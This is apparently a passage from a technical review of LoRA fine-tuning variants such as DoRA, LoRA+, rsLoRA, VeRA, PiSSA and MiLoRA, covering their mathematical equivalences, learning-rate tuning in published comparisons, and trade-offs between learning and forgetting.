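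A negative correlation also doesn't require separate control over length and direction, because ΔM is an absolute change in length, while ΔD depends on the size of the update relative to the column. If a column has length 1, adding 0.1 along it and 0.1 across it raises its length by about 0.10 and gives a ΔD of about 0.004. If a column in another layer has length 10, adding 0.3 in each direction raises its length by about 0.30 but gives a ΔD of only 0.0004. Layers like these would produce a negative correlation even though each update is split evenly between length and direction. This example doesn't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning differed on the same model, but it makes the sign of the correlation hard to interpret.

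Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for DoRA's negative slope. They compare two updates of equal size to the same column and show that the one that turns the column less must change its length more. But for small updates this is true of any method, because the parts of an update along and across the column are perpendicular. If the total size is fixed, one part can grow only if the other shrinks. By the same argument, LoRA would have a negative slope too.

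Their other theoretical argument is that dividing by the column length removes the part of V's gradient that points along the current column, which they expect to make optimization easier. Computing this exactly takes extra memory, so all their main experiments treat the column length as a constant when computing the gradient. The removal then doesn't happen, so any advantage DoRA had in these experiments did not depend on it. The gradient for V becomes the ordinary weight gradient times μj over the column length. At step zero that factor is 1, so B and A get the same gradients as in plain LoRA. DoRA still differs from LoRA after that step, because the model divides by the new column lengths when it computes its outputs. Treating the column length as a constant cut training memory by 24.4% on LLaMA-7B and changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. On VL-BART it cut memory by 12.4% and left accuracy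 unchanged.

The task scores only partly fit the claim that DoRA imitates full fine-tuning more closely than LoRA does. On VL-BART's image-and-text tasks, full fine-tuning averaged 77.3, LoRA 76.5 and DoRA 77.4. But when Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, another vision-language model, to follow instructions about images, full fine-tuning scored 66.5, LoRA 66.9 and DoRA 67.6. If DoRA imitated full fine-tuning more closely, it should have scored lower than LoRA there.

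DoRA's most cited gains are on eight commonsense question sets, where it averaged 78.4% on LLaMA-7B at rank 32 and LoRA averaged 74.7%. The LoRA score came from an earlier study, while Liu and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for DoRA. The gap was far larger at rank 8, where DoRA scored 77.96% and LoRA 40.74%. LoRA's 34-point fall from rank 32 to rank 8 looks to me more like the result of poor settings than a limit on what LoRA can express, because low ranks did well when Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate for each one.

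### LoRA+: a higher learning rate for B

LoRA normally trains A and B at the same learning rate. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) argue in *LoRA+* that B needs a higher one because the two matrices have opposite shapes. Each output of A is a sum over n inputs, while each output of B is a sum over only r. On a single training example, Adam changes every entry of A by about the learning rate, in a direction that depends on the sign of its input, so the n small changes add up in each output. At a width of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.0002, one step can change each of A's outputs by about 0.8 when the inputs have a typical size of 1. The same step changes each entry of B by only 0.0002.

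They make this precise by letting the width grow without limit. Their simplest model has n inputs and one output, so B shrinks to a single number b and A to a list of n numbers a. If U is the prediction error, a step of gradient descent with rates ηa and ηb changes the output by

```
−ηa·b²·|x|²·U  −  ηb·(a·x)²·U  +  ηa·ηb·b·(a·x)·|x|²·U²
```

The first term comes from training a, the second from training b, and the last from changing both at once. With the usual random initialization, a·x stays about the same size however wide the model is, while |x|² grows in proportion to n. ηb has to stay constant so that b's contribution neither vanishes nor explodes. After one step b is also of constant size, so a's contribution grows like ηa times n. ηa therefore has to shrink like 1/n, which means a single learning rate can't work for both a and b.

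Hayou and colleagues again conclude that B's rate should exceed A's by a factor proportional to n under Adam, but their argument is weaker here. By their own formulas, a shared rate proportional to 1/√n lets both matrices contribute a constant amount to the layer's output. Only the r numbers passed from A to B grow with n, and the entries of B shrink to match. They exclude this solution by requiring those r numbers to stay bounded, but acknowledge in a footnote that stability could be defined without that condition. Their formulas are consistent with the result of Li, Luo and colleagues, described in the previous section, that a shared rate proportional to 1/√n works under Adam.

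The theory ignores constant factors, so it can't give a specific ratio, and Hayou and colleagues searched for one experimentally. On RoBERTa-base, a small language model, a ratio of about 16 worked well when B started random and A at zero. With the usual start, the best ratio was between 4 and 8, and for Llama-7b it was between 2 and 4. Llama is more than five times as wide as RoBERTa, so its ratio should have been larger if only width mattered. But the tasks and models also differ in other ways, and the researchers found that the best ratio varied considerably with both.

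The LoRA+ paper reports accuracy gains of 1 to 2% and training up to twice as fast. After training on 100,000 instruction-following examples, Llama-7b scored about 1.3% higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with LoRA+ than with the best single learning rate for both LoRA matrices. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a single rate did nearly as well for Llama. The gains on smaller models were also larger on harder tasks. Unlike many comparisons in this field, these tuned the learning rate for plain LoRA, although searching over pairs of rates gives LoRA+ more chances to find a good run. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) also shows LoRA+ converging faster than LoRA.

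### How plain LoRA can reproduce LoRA+

Under Adam, LoRA+ is plain LoRA with different settings. Suppose that a LoRA+ run trains A at rate e and B at rate ke, with scale s. Now start a plain LoRA run in which A is k times larger, the scale is s/k, and both matrices train at rate ke. Writing A′ and B′ for the second run's matrices, the two runs stay in step for three reasons:

1. At the start A′ = kA and B′ = B, so (s/k)B′A′ = sBA. Both models produce the same outputs.
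2. If G is the gradient for the full weight, B′ has gradient (s/k)G(kA)ᵀ = sGAᵀ, the same as B. A′ has gradient (s/k)BᵀG, which is A's gradient divided by k.
3. Adam's rescaling of the gradients cancels the factor of 1/k. Whenever A moves by some multiple of e, A′ moves by the same multiple of ke and stays exactly k times as large. B and B′ move by the same amount.

The merged weights are therefore identical after every step. At the first step, A's gradient is zero and Adam without its epsilon term would divide zero by zero, so the proof treats A's update as zero.

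That safeguard, a small constant called epsilon in Adam's denominator, is one of three things that break the equivalence. Epsilon has a larger effect on A′ because the gradients of A′ are smaller, but dividing epsilon by k for A′ fixes this. Weight decay shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction proportional to its learning rate, so it shrinks A′ k times as fast as A. Gradient clipping limits the combined size of all the gradients, and A′ contributes less to that total than A does, so the limit can take effect at different steps in the two runs.

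Thinking Machines gives a more general version of this rule. Training under Adam stays the same if A's starting values and learning rate are multiplied by any p, B's learning rate is multiplied by any q, and alpha is divided by pq. The case above has p = k and q = 1. Setting p = 1 and q = 1/k is simpler still, because A starts at its usual size, both matrices train at rate e, and alpha is k times larger. B ends up k times smaller, but the merged weight is the same. The table shows three settings that produce the same model when the LoRA+ ratio is 16.

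| Set-up | Rate for A | Rate for B | Starting size of A | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA+ | 0.00002 | 0.00032 | Usual | 2 |
| Plain LoRA, larger A | 0.00032 | 0.00032 | 16 times usual | 0.125 |
| Plain LoRA, larger alpha | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | Usual | 32 |

Searching over both alpha and the learning rate in plain LoRA thus already covers LoRA+, but searching over the learning rate alone does not. Raising only B's rate, as LoRA+ does, makes the first updates larger without speeding up A, whereas raising a shared rate also makes A leave its starting values sooner.

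Thinking Machines could not improve on the standard settings of an alpha of 32 and equal learning rates for the two matrices. LoRA+ did show gains from unequal rates, but the experiments differed in model, data and measure, so the results may not conflict. Hayou and colleagues also trained Llama-7b on the instruction data with an alpha of 16 and a rank of 64, which scales the update by only 0.25. Given the equivalence, a higher alpha would probably have brought much the same gain as LoRA+.

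### rsLoRA: dividing alpha by the square root of the rank

Rank-stabilized LoRA (rsLoRA) scales the update by alpha/√r instead of alpha/r. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argues that dividing by r shrinks the update too much at high ranks, which slows learning and wastes the extra parameters. *Starjob* (2025), which uses rsLoRA to train a model to schedule jobs on machines, summarizes his theoretical result that updates remain stable as the rank grows only if the scale falls in proportion to 1/√r.

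The first training step shows where the square root can come from. Under plain gradient descent, the scale s multiplies the update twice, once in B's gradient and again when the layer multiplies BA by s, so the weight changes by −ηs²GAᵀA. The matrix AᵀA is a sum of r pieces of similar size, so on average it grows in proportion to r, and s must shrink in proportion to 1/√r to keep the step size constant.

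Adam changes this calculation because it removes the scale s from B's gradient. The scale then enters the calculation only once, while the layer still sums r terms that point in the same direction on average, so s has to shrink in proportion to 1/r. Thinking Machines use this reasoning to explain why their early learning curves were almost identical at every rank with the usual division by r. With that scale, the best learning rate also changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

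Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction-following examples using AdamW, a version of Adam. He tested ranks from 4 to 2,048 with a learning rate of 0.00005 throughout. Higher ranks helped under rsLoRA but made little difference under plain LoRA. With the same alpha, rsLoRA's scale at rank 2,048 is 45 times plain LoRA's, which under Adam makes the first change to the weights 45 times as large. The improvement could come from the larger steps as easily as from the higher rank, and tuning the learning rate at each rank would help separate the two effects. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) compares such learning-rate searches for different scales and starting points.

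Applied work tends to adopt rsLoRA because of the original claim. *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026), for example, chose it on the grounds that dividing by r is "overly aggressive" and can make gradients collapse. But rsLoRA is identical to plain LoRA with alpha multiplied by √r, whatever the optimizer. Under the conditions described above, it is also identical to LoRA+ with a ratio of √r. The table gives the scales for an alpha of 64.

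| Rank | Plain LoRA's scale | rsLoRA's scale | Equivalent LoRA+ ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 22.6 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 2 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 4 | 16 |

Repeating an rsLoRA study with plain LoRA requires a larger alpha to keep the same scale. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* used an alpha of 64 and a rank of 32, which give a scale of 11.3 in rsLoRA but 2 in plain LoRA, so plain LoRA would need an alpha of about 362 to match. If alpha stayed at 64 and the learning rate were the same, the first change to the weights would be less than a fifth as large. If that repeat produced less misaligned behaviour, the likeliest explanation would be weaker training. Matching the task score wouldn't fully solve the problem, since alpha also affected forgetting in the runs by Shuttleworth and colleagues.

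### VeRA: training only the multipliers

VeRA, or vector-based random matrix adaptation, goes in the opposite direction from DoRA and removes most of LoRA's freedom. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, write each layer's two trained lists of multipliers as d and b, and apply them around the shared, frozen A and B:

```
h = W0·x + diag(b)·B·diag(d)·A·x
```

Here diag(b) is a matrix with the entries of b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A turns the input into r numbers, d rescales each of them, B expands them to the size of the output, and b rescales each entry of the output. Since b starts at zero, training begins at the pretrained model.

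In the earlier 4096 by 4096 example at rank 16, VeRA trains the 4,096 entries of b and the 16 entries of d, or 4,112 numbers in total. *FRoD* (2025), which proposes another adapter, uses this total as the number of dimensions in VeRA's set of updates. The correct number is 4,111, because doubling b and halving d leaves the update unchanged. LoRA's set of updates at rank 16 has 130,816 dimensions, about 32 times as many.

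| Method | Rank setting | Trainable numbers | Highest possible rank of the net update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA, LoRA+ or rsLoRA | 16 | 131,072 | 16 |
| DoRA | 16 | 135,168 | 4,096 |
| VeRA | 16 | 4,112 | 16 |
| VeRA | 1,024 | 5,120 | 1,024 |

VeRA is more restrictive than its parameter count alone would suggest. LoRA trains A, so it can learn which input directions matter for a task, whereas VeRA can respond only to the r directions in its fixed, random A. Suppose the matrix has two inputs and two outputs, the rank is one, and A is (0.6, 0.8). Every VeRA update then has rows proportional to (0.6, 0.8). If the task requires adding 1 to the top left entry and changing nothing else, the closest VeRA can get is to add 0.36 there and 0.48 to the entry beside it. LoRA could start from the same A and train it to (1, 0), which would allow the exact update.

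In a large matrix with input width n, r random directions capture on average r/n of the squared length of any particular input direction. At width 4,096, this is 0.4% for rank 16 and 25% for rank 1,024. VeRA can use high ranks with few trainable parameters, since each extra rank adds only one trainable number per layer, but even at rank 1,024 the random directions miss most of a given input direction. This restriction comes from freezing the random matrices. Sharing them across layers saves storage and doesn't restrict any single layer further.

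VeRA can still perform well because a task rarely requires one exact update. Kopiczko and colleagues used it to train Llama 2 7B to follow instructions with 1.4 million trainable parameters. Liu and colleagues compared VeRA with LoRA on the same model, using 10,000 training examples and having GPT-4 rate answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale. LoRA scored 5.7 and VeRA scored 5.5 with less than a hundredth as many trainable parameters. The gap was wider on the older LLaMA-7B, where LoRA scored 5.1 and VeRA 4.3. Combining VeRA with DoRA's magnitudes raised its scores to 6.0 on Llama 2 7B and 5.0 on LLaMA-7B. Adding a trainable length for each column may therefore make up for some of the updates that VeRA's frozen matrices rule out, although differences this small on 80 questions could partly be noise.

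In VeRA, the random seed determines which updates are possible, whereas in plain LoRA it only changes where A starts, and training can still reach any update of rank r. Comparing VeRA with another method therefore requires several draws of the frozen matrices as well as several orderings of the training data. Reloading a saved VeRA adapter also requires the original A and B, or the seed that generated them, because the trained multipliers are useful only with that pair.

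## Whether the variants still beat plain LoRA once learning rates are tuned

Plain LoRA can reproduce LoRA+ and rsLoRA with different settings. It can't reproduce PiSSA, MiLoRA or DoRA this way, but step size may still explain much of their reported advantage. Methods reach their best scores at different learning rates and can score far below their best at the wrong one. Yet most papers compare a new variant with LoRA at a single shared rate, which may suit one method much better than the other. A gain found that way could come from the rate rather than the method.

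### How a shared rate can create a gain

Lee and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They trained Gemma-3-1B on 100,000 maths examples with rank-128 adapters, used 64 examples per training step, and tried 12 learning rates for each method. The table gives accuracy at seven of those rates, averaged over three runs and two maths tests.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
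| 0.00002 | 9.12% | 13.67% | 11.25% |
| 0.000063 | 13.23% | 18.11% | 15.54% |
| 0.0002 | 17.54% | 20.68% | 19.56% |
| 0.00036 | 19.73% | 20.59% | 20.03% |
| 0.00063 | 20.46% | 19.11% | 19.60% |
| 0.0011 | 19.83% | 15.53% | 17.93% |
| 0.002 | 13.33% | 9.57% | 13.65% |

When each method uses its best learning rate, PiSSA scores 20.68% and plain LoRA 20.46%. That 0.22-point difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of individual runs at those rates, which is about 0.8 points. When both methods use the same rate, PiSSA leads by 4.55 points at 0.00002, the rate Meng and colleagues used when they introduced it, but LoRA leads by 4.30 points at 0.0011.

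One can split the gap at any shared rate into three parts:

```
PiSSA's lead = difference between the two peaks
             + LoRA's shortfall from its own peak
             − PiSSA's shortfall from its own peak
```

At a learning rate of 0.00002, this gives 0.22 + 11.34 − 7.01 = 4.55. PiSSA leads almost entirely because LoRA is further from its best rate. Both models are badly undertrained at that rate, and even PiSSA scores a third less than it could. At 0.0011, the sum is 0.22 + 0.63 − 5.15 = −4.30, so LoRA appears to beat PiSSA.

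Results were similar for Llama-2-7B at rank 32 with 128 examples per step. At a learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA scored 23.98% and LoRA 19.93%, but at their best learning rates, LoRA scored 34.62% and PiSSA 34.31%.

With some models, LoRA is less sensitive to the learning rate. On Qwen3-0.6B at rank 128, LoRA scored between 48.4% and 49.6% at every rate from 0.00002 to 0.00036. PiSSA's best rate there, 0.00002, is a tenth of LoRA's. Comparing the two methods at PiSSA's best rate would put PiSSA only about one point ahead, while comparing them at LoRA's best rate would put it almost six points behind. Because LoRA's scores vary so little, which rate scores best is partly luck, and the tenfold ratio is only approximate. PiSSA may need the lower rate because of the curvature of the loss at the start of training.

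The comparison is biased towards a new variant when researchers choose a learning rate while developing it, or copy a rate that happens to suit it from an earlier paper, and then run LoRA at the same rate. The arithmetic itself doesn't favour new methods in general.

### What the tuned comparisons found

Lee and colleagues compared plain LoRA with nine variants. Five change the starting values: PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA and the double random start. DoRA and two newer methods, GraLoRA and RandLoRA, change the form of the update. GraLoRA divides the weight matrix into a grid of blocks, each with its own small adapter. Like VeRA, RandLoRA trains only multipliers for frozen random matrices, but it adds up many low-rank pieces instead of using one, so its update can have full rank. The ninth variant, LoFT, adjusts the gradients and Adam's running averages to make training imitate full fine-tuning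 more closely.

The four models ranged from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, and the tasks covered maths, coding, commonsense questions and following instructions. The researchers mostly tested learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001, with four values per factor of ten, and widened the range where needed to find a peak. For some of the models, they also varied the rank from 4 to 256 and the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 16 to 512. They kept the scale at 1 throughout. The table shows how far apart the methods' best scores were at rank 128.

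| Model and task | Methods, including LoRA | Runs per setting | Gap between highest and lowest peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, maths | 10 | 3 | 0.84 points |
| Gemma-3-1B, maths | 5 | 3 | 0.52 points |
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 5 | 1 | 0.43 points |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1 | 1.75 points |
| Llama-2-13B, maths | 5 | 1 | 1.81 points |

On Qwen3-0.6B, GraLoRA scored highest, LoRA-GA was 0.02 points behind and OLoRA scored lowest. On Llama-2-13B, no variant beat LoRA by more than 0.61 points at either of the two ranks tested, so most of the gap in the last row comes from a variant that did worse than LoRA.

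These results support the paper's claim that tuned methods finish within one to two points of each other, but the evidence is more limited than the number of variants and models suggests. All ten methods were compared only on the two smallest models, on maths with Qwen3-0.6B and on commonsense questions with Gemma-3-1B at rank 4, where they all peaked at about 37%. The instruction-following test compared only LoRA and DoRA, whose best scores were 28.20% and 27.42%. It could hardly have shown a difference between them, because LoRA scored between 26.6% and 28.2% at every learning rate tested, across a 300-fold range.

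Three runs are also too few to rule out small differences between the methods. The difference between the Gemma peaks of 20.68% and 20.46% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the data are consistent with no difference, but also with a real difference of one point in either direction. Each peak is also the highest of a dozen noisy test scores, which slightly inflates every method's result.

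Li and colleagues avoided that last problem by choosing each learning rate on separate development data before running the final test. They compared LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA on grade-school maths, using two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at three adapter sizes each. In these six settings, the best and worst methods were never more than 1.71 points apart, and each method came first or tied for first at least once.

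Their coding results include a larger gap on HumanEval+, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.45% with PiSSA and 36.99% with LoRA. Repeated runs of either method varied by less than a point. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so PiSSA solved about six more. On MBPP+, another set of short programming tasks, the same PiSSA models scored 0.9 points below LoRA. PiSSA may have helped with one kind of problem, but it was not consistently better at coding, and it forgot more than LoRA.

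A study by He and colleagues tested more variants than either of these groups. It ran over 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 tasks, including image classification, and found that results depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting. With suitable settings, LoRA matched or beat most of the variants. Lee and colleagues note that this study used language models of only one size, with a fixed rank and length of training. Still, the two groups used different codebases and reached much the same conclusion, so a bug in one implementation is unlikely to explain it.

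### How often published comparisons tune both methods

Lee and colleagues also checked 64 papers that propose a way to improve on LoRA and compare it with plain LoRA on text-generating language models. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate for LoRA, including the papers that introduced PiSSA, MiLoRA, DoRA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA. Only two tuned the batch size, and only one varied learning rate, batch size and rank.

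The researchers counted a learning rate as tuned only if a paper tried at least three values on the relevant kind of model. Some of the 46 therefore did a little tuning. The LoRA-GA paper tried two values, and others tuned only on smaller models such as RoBERTa. But many papers that did search reported only their best result, so readers can't tell whether the search reached each method's peak performance.

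Li and colleagues applied a stricter standard to a different set of papers, those behind the methods in Hugging Face's PEFT library. By coincidence, 64 of these also contained a comparison they could assess. Only seven documented choosing from at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main baseline, using validation data separate from the test data. Most of the other 57 had unclear documentation, so some of them may have tuned properly. Nine of the 64 reported the uncertainty from repeated runs of both methods. In 63, both methods clearly started from the same pretrained model, so researchers do control the conditions that are easy to control.

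An untuned comparison can still give the right answer, so the audits show only that most published comparisons don't rule out the learning rate as an explanation for their gains. The evidence that it explains many of those gains comes from the tuned experiments.

### PiSSA against MiLoRA

PiSSA starts from the largest components of each pretrained matrix and MiLoRA from the smallest, yet both beat LoRA in their original papers on what appear to be the same maths tests. The choice of learning rate is one possible explanation. In the Gemma results above, PiSSA beats MiLoRA by 2.4 points at a learning rate of 0.00002 and loses to it by 2.4 points at 0.0011.

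Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, attribute the dispute to batch size instead. They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 maths examples at rank 128, tuning the learning rate separately for each of nine batch sizes. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones. The original MiLoRA experiments had used smaller batches than the PiSSA experiments, so each team had tested its method at a batch size that favoured it. Batch size alone could change accuracy by more than 10 points, and plain LoRA beat both variants when each method used its best batch size.

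Lee and Lee call this a bias in the evaluation, which is a fair criticism of the original claims. But they retuned the learning rate at every batch size, so a badly chosen rate can't explain why the ranking of the two methods reversed. The difference between the methods seems to depend on the training conditions.

The number of training steps is a plausible reason. Each run went through the data once, which meant about 200 steps at a batch size of 512 and 6,250 at a batch size of 16. Meng and colleagues designed PiSSA to learn quickly from the start, which should help most when there are few steps. In a separate test with 200 steps at every batch size, Lee and Lee found that larger batches improved accuracy up to a point. This suggests that large batches did badly in the main experiment partly because the runs were too short. Lee and Lee did not test whether short runs also explain PiSSA's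 advantage over MiLoRA.

The tuned scores from Lee and colleagues only partly fit this pattern. On Gemma-3-1B at rank 128, PiSSA and MiLoRA tied at a batch size of 16, and PiSSA led by about 0.65 points at batch sizes of 64 and 128. On Qwen3-0.6B at rank 8, MiLoRA led by 0.9 to 1.0 points at all three batch sizes. Rank or model may therefore affect which of the two scores higher as much as batch size does.

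The two research groups disagree about what to tune first. Lee and colleagues say the learning rate, because PiSSA on Gemma scored at most 16.1% at a rate of 0.00002 with the three batch sizes they tried, but reached about 20.6% with each once they tuned the rate. Lee and Lee reply that this comparison covers too few batch sizes, and that no learning rate can make up for a bad batch size. Both groups could be right if batch size mainly hurts results outside the range from 16 to 128. Lee and colleagues found that the best scores of both LoRA and PiSSA dropped at batch sizes of 256 and above, even with the learning rate tuned. Thinking Machines also found that large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. An experimenter with a limited budget would do best to choose a moderate batch size and focus on tuning the learning rate.

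### What could remain of the variants' advantages

Small differences at particular ranks may be real. On maths with Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, almost caught up at 64 and led by 0.33 points at 256. MiLoRA tended to do the reverse. DoRA's largest gains came at rank 8, where it beat LoRA by 1.1 points on maths and 0.95 on code. But Lee and colleagues made 56 comparisons, testing four variants against LoRA at seven ranks on two tasks, and chance alone could produce some one-point gaps. PiSSA's gradual improvement with rank is less likely to be chance than any single gap, but its lead at rank 256 is too small to matter.

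DoRA has the strongest evidence for a general advantage. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, it had a higher average score than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons: all four on coding, all four on generating pictures of a cat, and two of six on maths. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, DoRA would win at least 10 about 9% of the time. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because the two coding tests used the same trained models. These results and those of Lee and colleagues are consistent with an advantage of about half a point, but also with no advantage.

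Faster learning could be valuable even if every method ends at the same score, and the PiSSA and LoRA-GA papers both claim it. But the benefit is slight if a variant is faster only at a low learning rate, because raising the rate also speeds up LoRA. Lee and colleagues varied the number of maths examples from 5,000 to 395,000 on Gemma-3-1B and retuned the learning rate, and the methods improved at almost the same pace. At a batch size of 64, 5,000 examples give only 78 training steps, so a large early advantage should have been visible. The test did not include LoRA-GA, so its claim of faster convergence remains untested at tuned rates. PiSSA's better results with large batches are the main sign that some benefit survives tuning.

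A variant that works over a wider range of learning rates could also help people who can't run a search. At a batch size of 64 on Gemma-3-1B, LoRA, DoRA, MiLoRA and the double random start each scored at least 18.5% at three of the 12 rates, and PiSSA did so at four. This suggests that the variants mostly shift the range of good rates and hardly widen it.

The largest model in these comparisons had 13 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. Lee and colleagues used only pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants, whereas safety experiments on refusals start from models that already refuse harmful requests. The general point about learning rates should carry over to those models, but the finding that scores end up within two points may not, because it comes from particular tasks and models. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that some variants they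 didn't test have beaten LoRA in other researchers' learning-rate searches. LoRA-One, for example, reported a gain of about two points on Llama.

Neither LoRA+ nor VeRA is among the nine variants. Lee and colleagues left out VeRA because it trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, which makes a direct comparison difficult. A fair test would measure how much accuracy VeRA loses by being so small, which a peak score alone can't show. They also fixed both alpha and the starting size of A, so their search did not include the settings with which plain LoRA would match LoRA+. They justify the fixed scale by citing theoretical work that treats tuning the learning rate as equivalent to tuning the scale, and an earlier sweep by Biderman and colleagues in which a scale of 2 did only slightly better than 1. This evidence makes it unlikely that they missed a large gain. The papers that introduced LoRA+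 and VeRA are among the 18 in the first audit that did tune LoRA's learning rate, so the criticism of untuned baselines applies to them less than to PiSSA or DoRA.

Anyone who repeats an experiment with another variant therefore needs to search for its learning rate again, and a thorough search takes a lot of compute. Lee and Lee estimate that one method's curve across all nine batch sizes takes about 1,058 GPU hours. They found that the best batch size changes little with rank or model size but changes with the amount of data, so they recommend finding it with a small model and a low rank on the full dataset. For the learning rate, Lee and colleagues suggest starting from what is known about each variant relative to LoRA. LoRA-GA's best rate was less than a tenth of LoRA's on both models they tested it on, while DoRA's was similar to LoRA's. The best rate also changes with rank, and *Learning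 Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* offers a way to predict by how much.

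## Whether the variants change how much is forgotten

A variant tuned to match plain LoRA's task score can still cause more or less forgetting than LoRA. Forgetting is harder to compare fairly than task scores, because training that teaches a model more about the new task usually also makes it lose more of its other abilities. Longer runs and higher learning rates tend to do both. If a variant forgets less than LoRA, that may be because it learned less.

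### Moving along the frontier or shifting it

A training method's learning-forgetting frontier is the set of training runs for which no other run with that method both learns more and forgets less. Researchers can find it by training many models with the method, varying the learning rate, the rank and the length of training, and plotting how much each model learned against how much it forgot.

Suppose three LoRA runs, all on the frontier, gain 5, 8 and 10 points on the new task and lose 1, 3 and 7 points elsewhere. A variant that gains 6 points and loses 1.5 forgets less than two of these runs, but it has only moved along the frontier, because LoRA could probably match it with slightly more training than the first run had. A variant that gains 10 points and loses 3 has shifted the frontier, because LoRA loses 7 points for the same gain.

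*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) proposes adding a penalty to LoRA training for weight changes that are likely to harm performance on older data. The penalty cut forgetting by about four percentage points, which the paper describes as a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Making the penalty stronger reduced forgetting further but made the model learn less or more slowly, which is movement along the frontier rather than an improvement in the trade-off.

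### Plain LoRA against full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared plain LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, the usual starting point for this subject. They trained Llama-2-7B on code and on maths, in each case using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or a smaller set of questions with answers. They used LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256 and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They measured learning with HumanEval for code and GSM8K for maths, and forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

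In most of the runs, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3% on HumanEval and LoRA at rank 256 scored 22.4%, but the general score was 54.5% for full fine-tuning and 61.7% for LoRA. LoRA may have forgotten less here only because it learned less. A better test is to compare runs that learned about the same amount, as the table below does. In the table, LoRA has rank 256 and an epoch is one pass through the data.

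| Training data | Method and length of training | Task score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Code, raw text | Full fine-tuning, 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Code, questions and answers | LoRA, 4 epochs | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Code, questions and answers | Full fine-tuning, 8 epochs | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Maths, raw text | LoRA, 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% |
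| Maths, raw text | Full fine-tuning, 4 billion tokens | 22.4% | 62.9% |
| Maths, questions and answers | LoRA, 4 epochs | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| Maths, questions and answers | Full fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 64.1% | 59.9% |

On coding questions, LoRA clearly offered a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. It learned as much as full fine-tuning and kept 18.5 more points of general accuracy. Full fine-tuning's general score had already fallen to 59.5% after one epoch, so stopping it earlier would not have closed the gap. Full fine-tuning did better in maths. On raw text, it passed LoRA's best score after a quarter as many tokens and forgot slightly less. The maths gaps are small enough to be noise, and Biderman and colleagues say the mixed results make it hard to conclude that the two methods have fundamentally different trade-offs.

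Forgetting also depends on how long training lasts. On a broad mixture of chat, maths and other data, full fine-tuning had the best general score after two epochs, at 66.0%, and the worst after six, at 62.1%. LoRA at rank 16 stayed above 64% throughout. A lower rank also reduces forgetting. After 16 epochs on the coding questions, the general score was 60.9% at rank 16, 51.7% at rank 256 and 41.4% with full fine-tuning.

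Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both fitted the new task equally well, but that LoRA could forget more at high learning rates. This advantage therefore depends on the learning rate, and so does any comparison of forgetting between LoRA and its variants. Biderman and colleagues left the variants to later work.

### One learning rate for every method

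*PEFT-Arena*, published in May 2026, compares many of those variants on Qwen2.5-7B, trained for four epochs on 50,000 maths problems. It measures learning with three maths tests, two of them drawn from competitions. Its general score averages results on tests of following instructions, answering factual questions and reasoning. The table gives results for adapters of roughly equal size, except VeRA, which trained about a fourteenth as many parameters as LoRA.

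| Method | Maths score | General score | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.30% | 46.97% | – |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.47% | 39.22% | −7.75 |
| DoRA, rank 8 | 42.33% | 40.25% | −6.72 |
| MiLoRA, rank 8 | 42.60% | 37.62% | −9.35 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 44.53% | 24.78% | −22.19 |
| VeRA, rank 256 | 39.43% | 47.25% | +0.28 |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning, block size 32 | 46.93% | 44.37% | −2.60 |

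Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) is not a LoRA variant. It multiplies each pretrained matrix by a trainable rotation, which leaves the matrix's singular values unchanged.

The benchmark has one run per setting, but its LoRA results give a rough idea of the noise. At ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, LoRA's general scores were 41.66%, 39.22%, 34.91% and 38.21%. LoRA learned more at rank 32 than at rank 16, yet its general score was 3.3 points higher, which is hard to explain as an effect of rank. That gap is larger than any gap between LoRA, DoRA and MiLoRA at rank 8, so the benchmark can't show which of the three forgets least.

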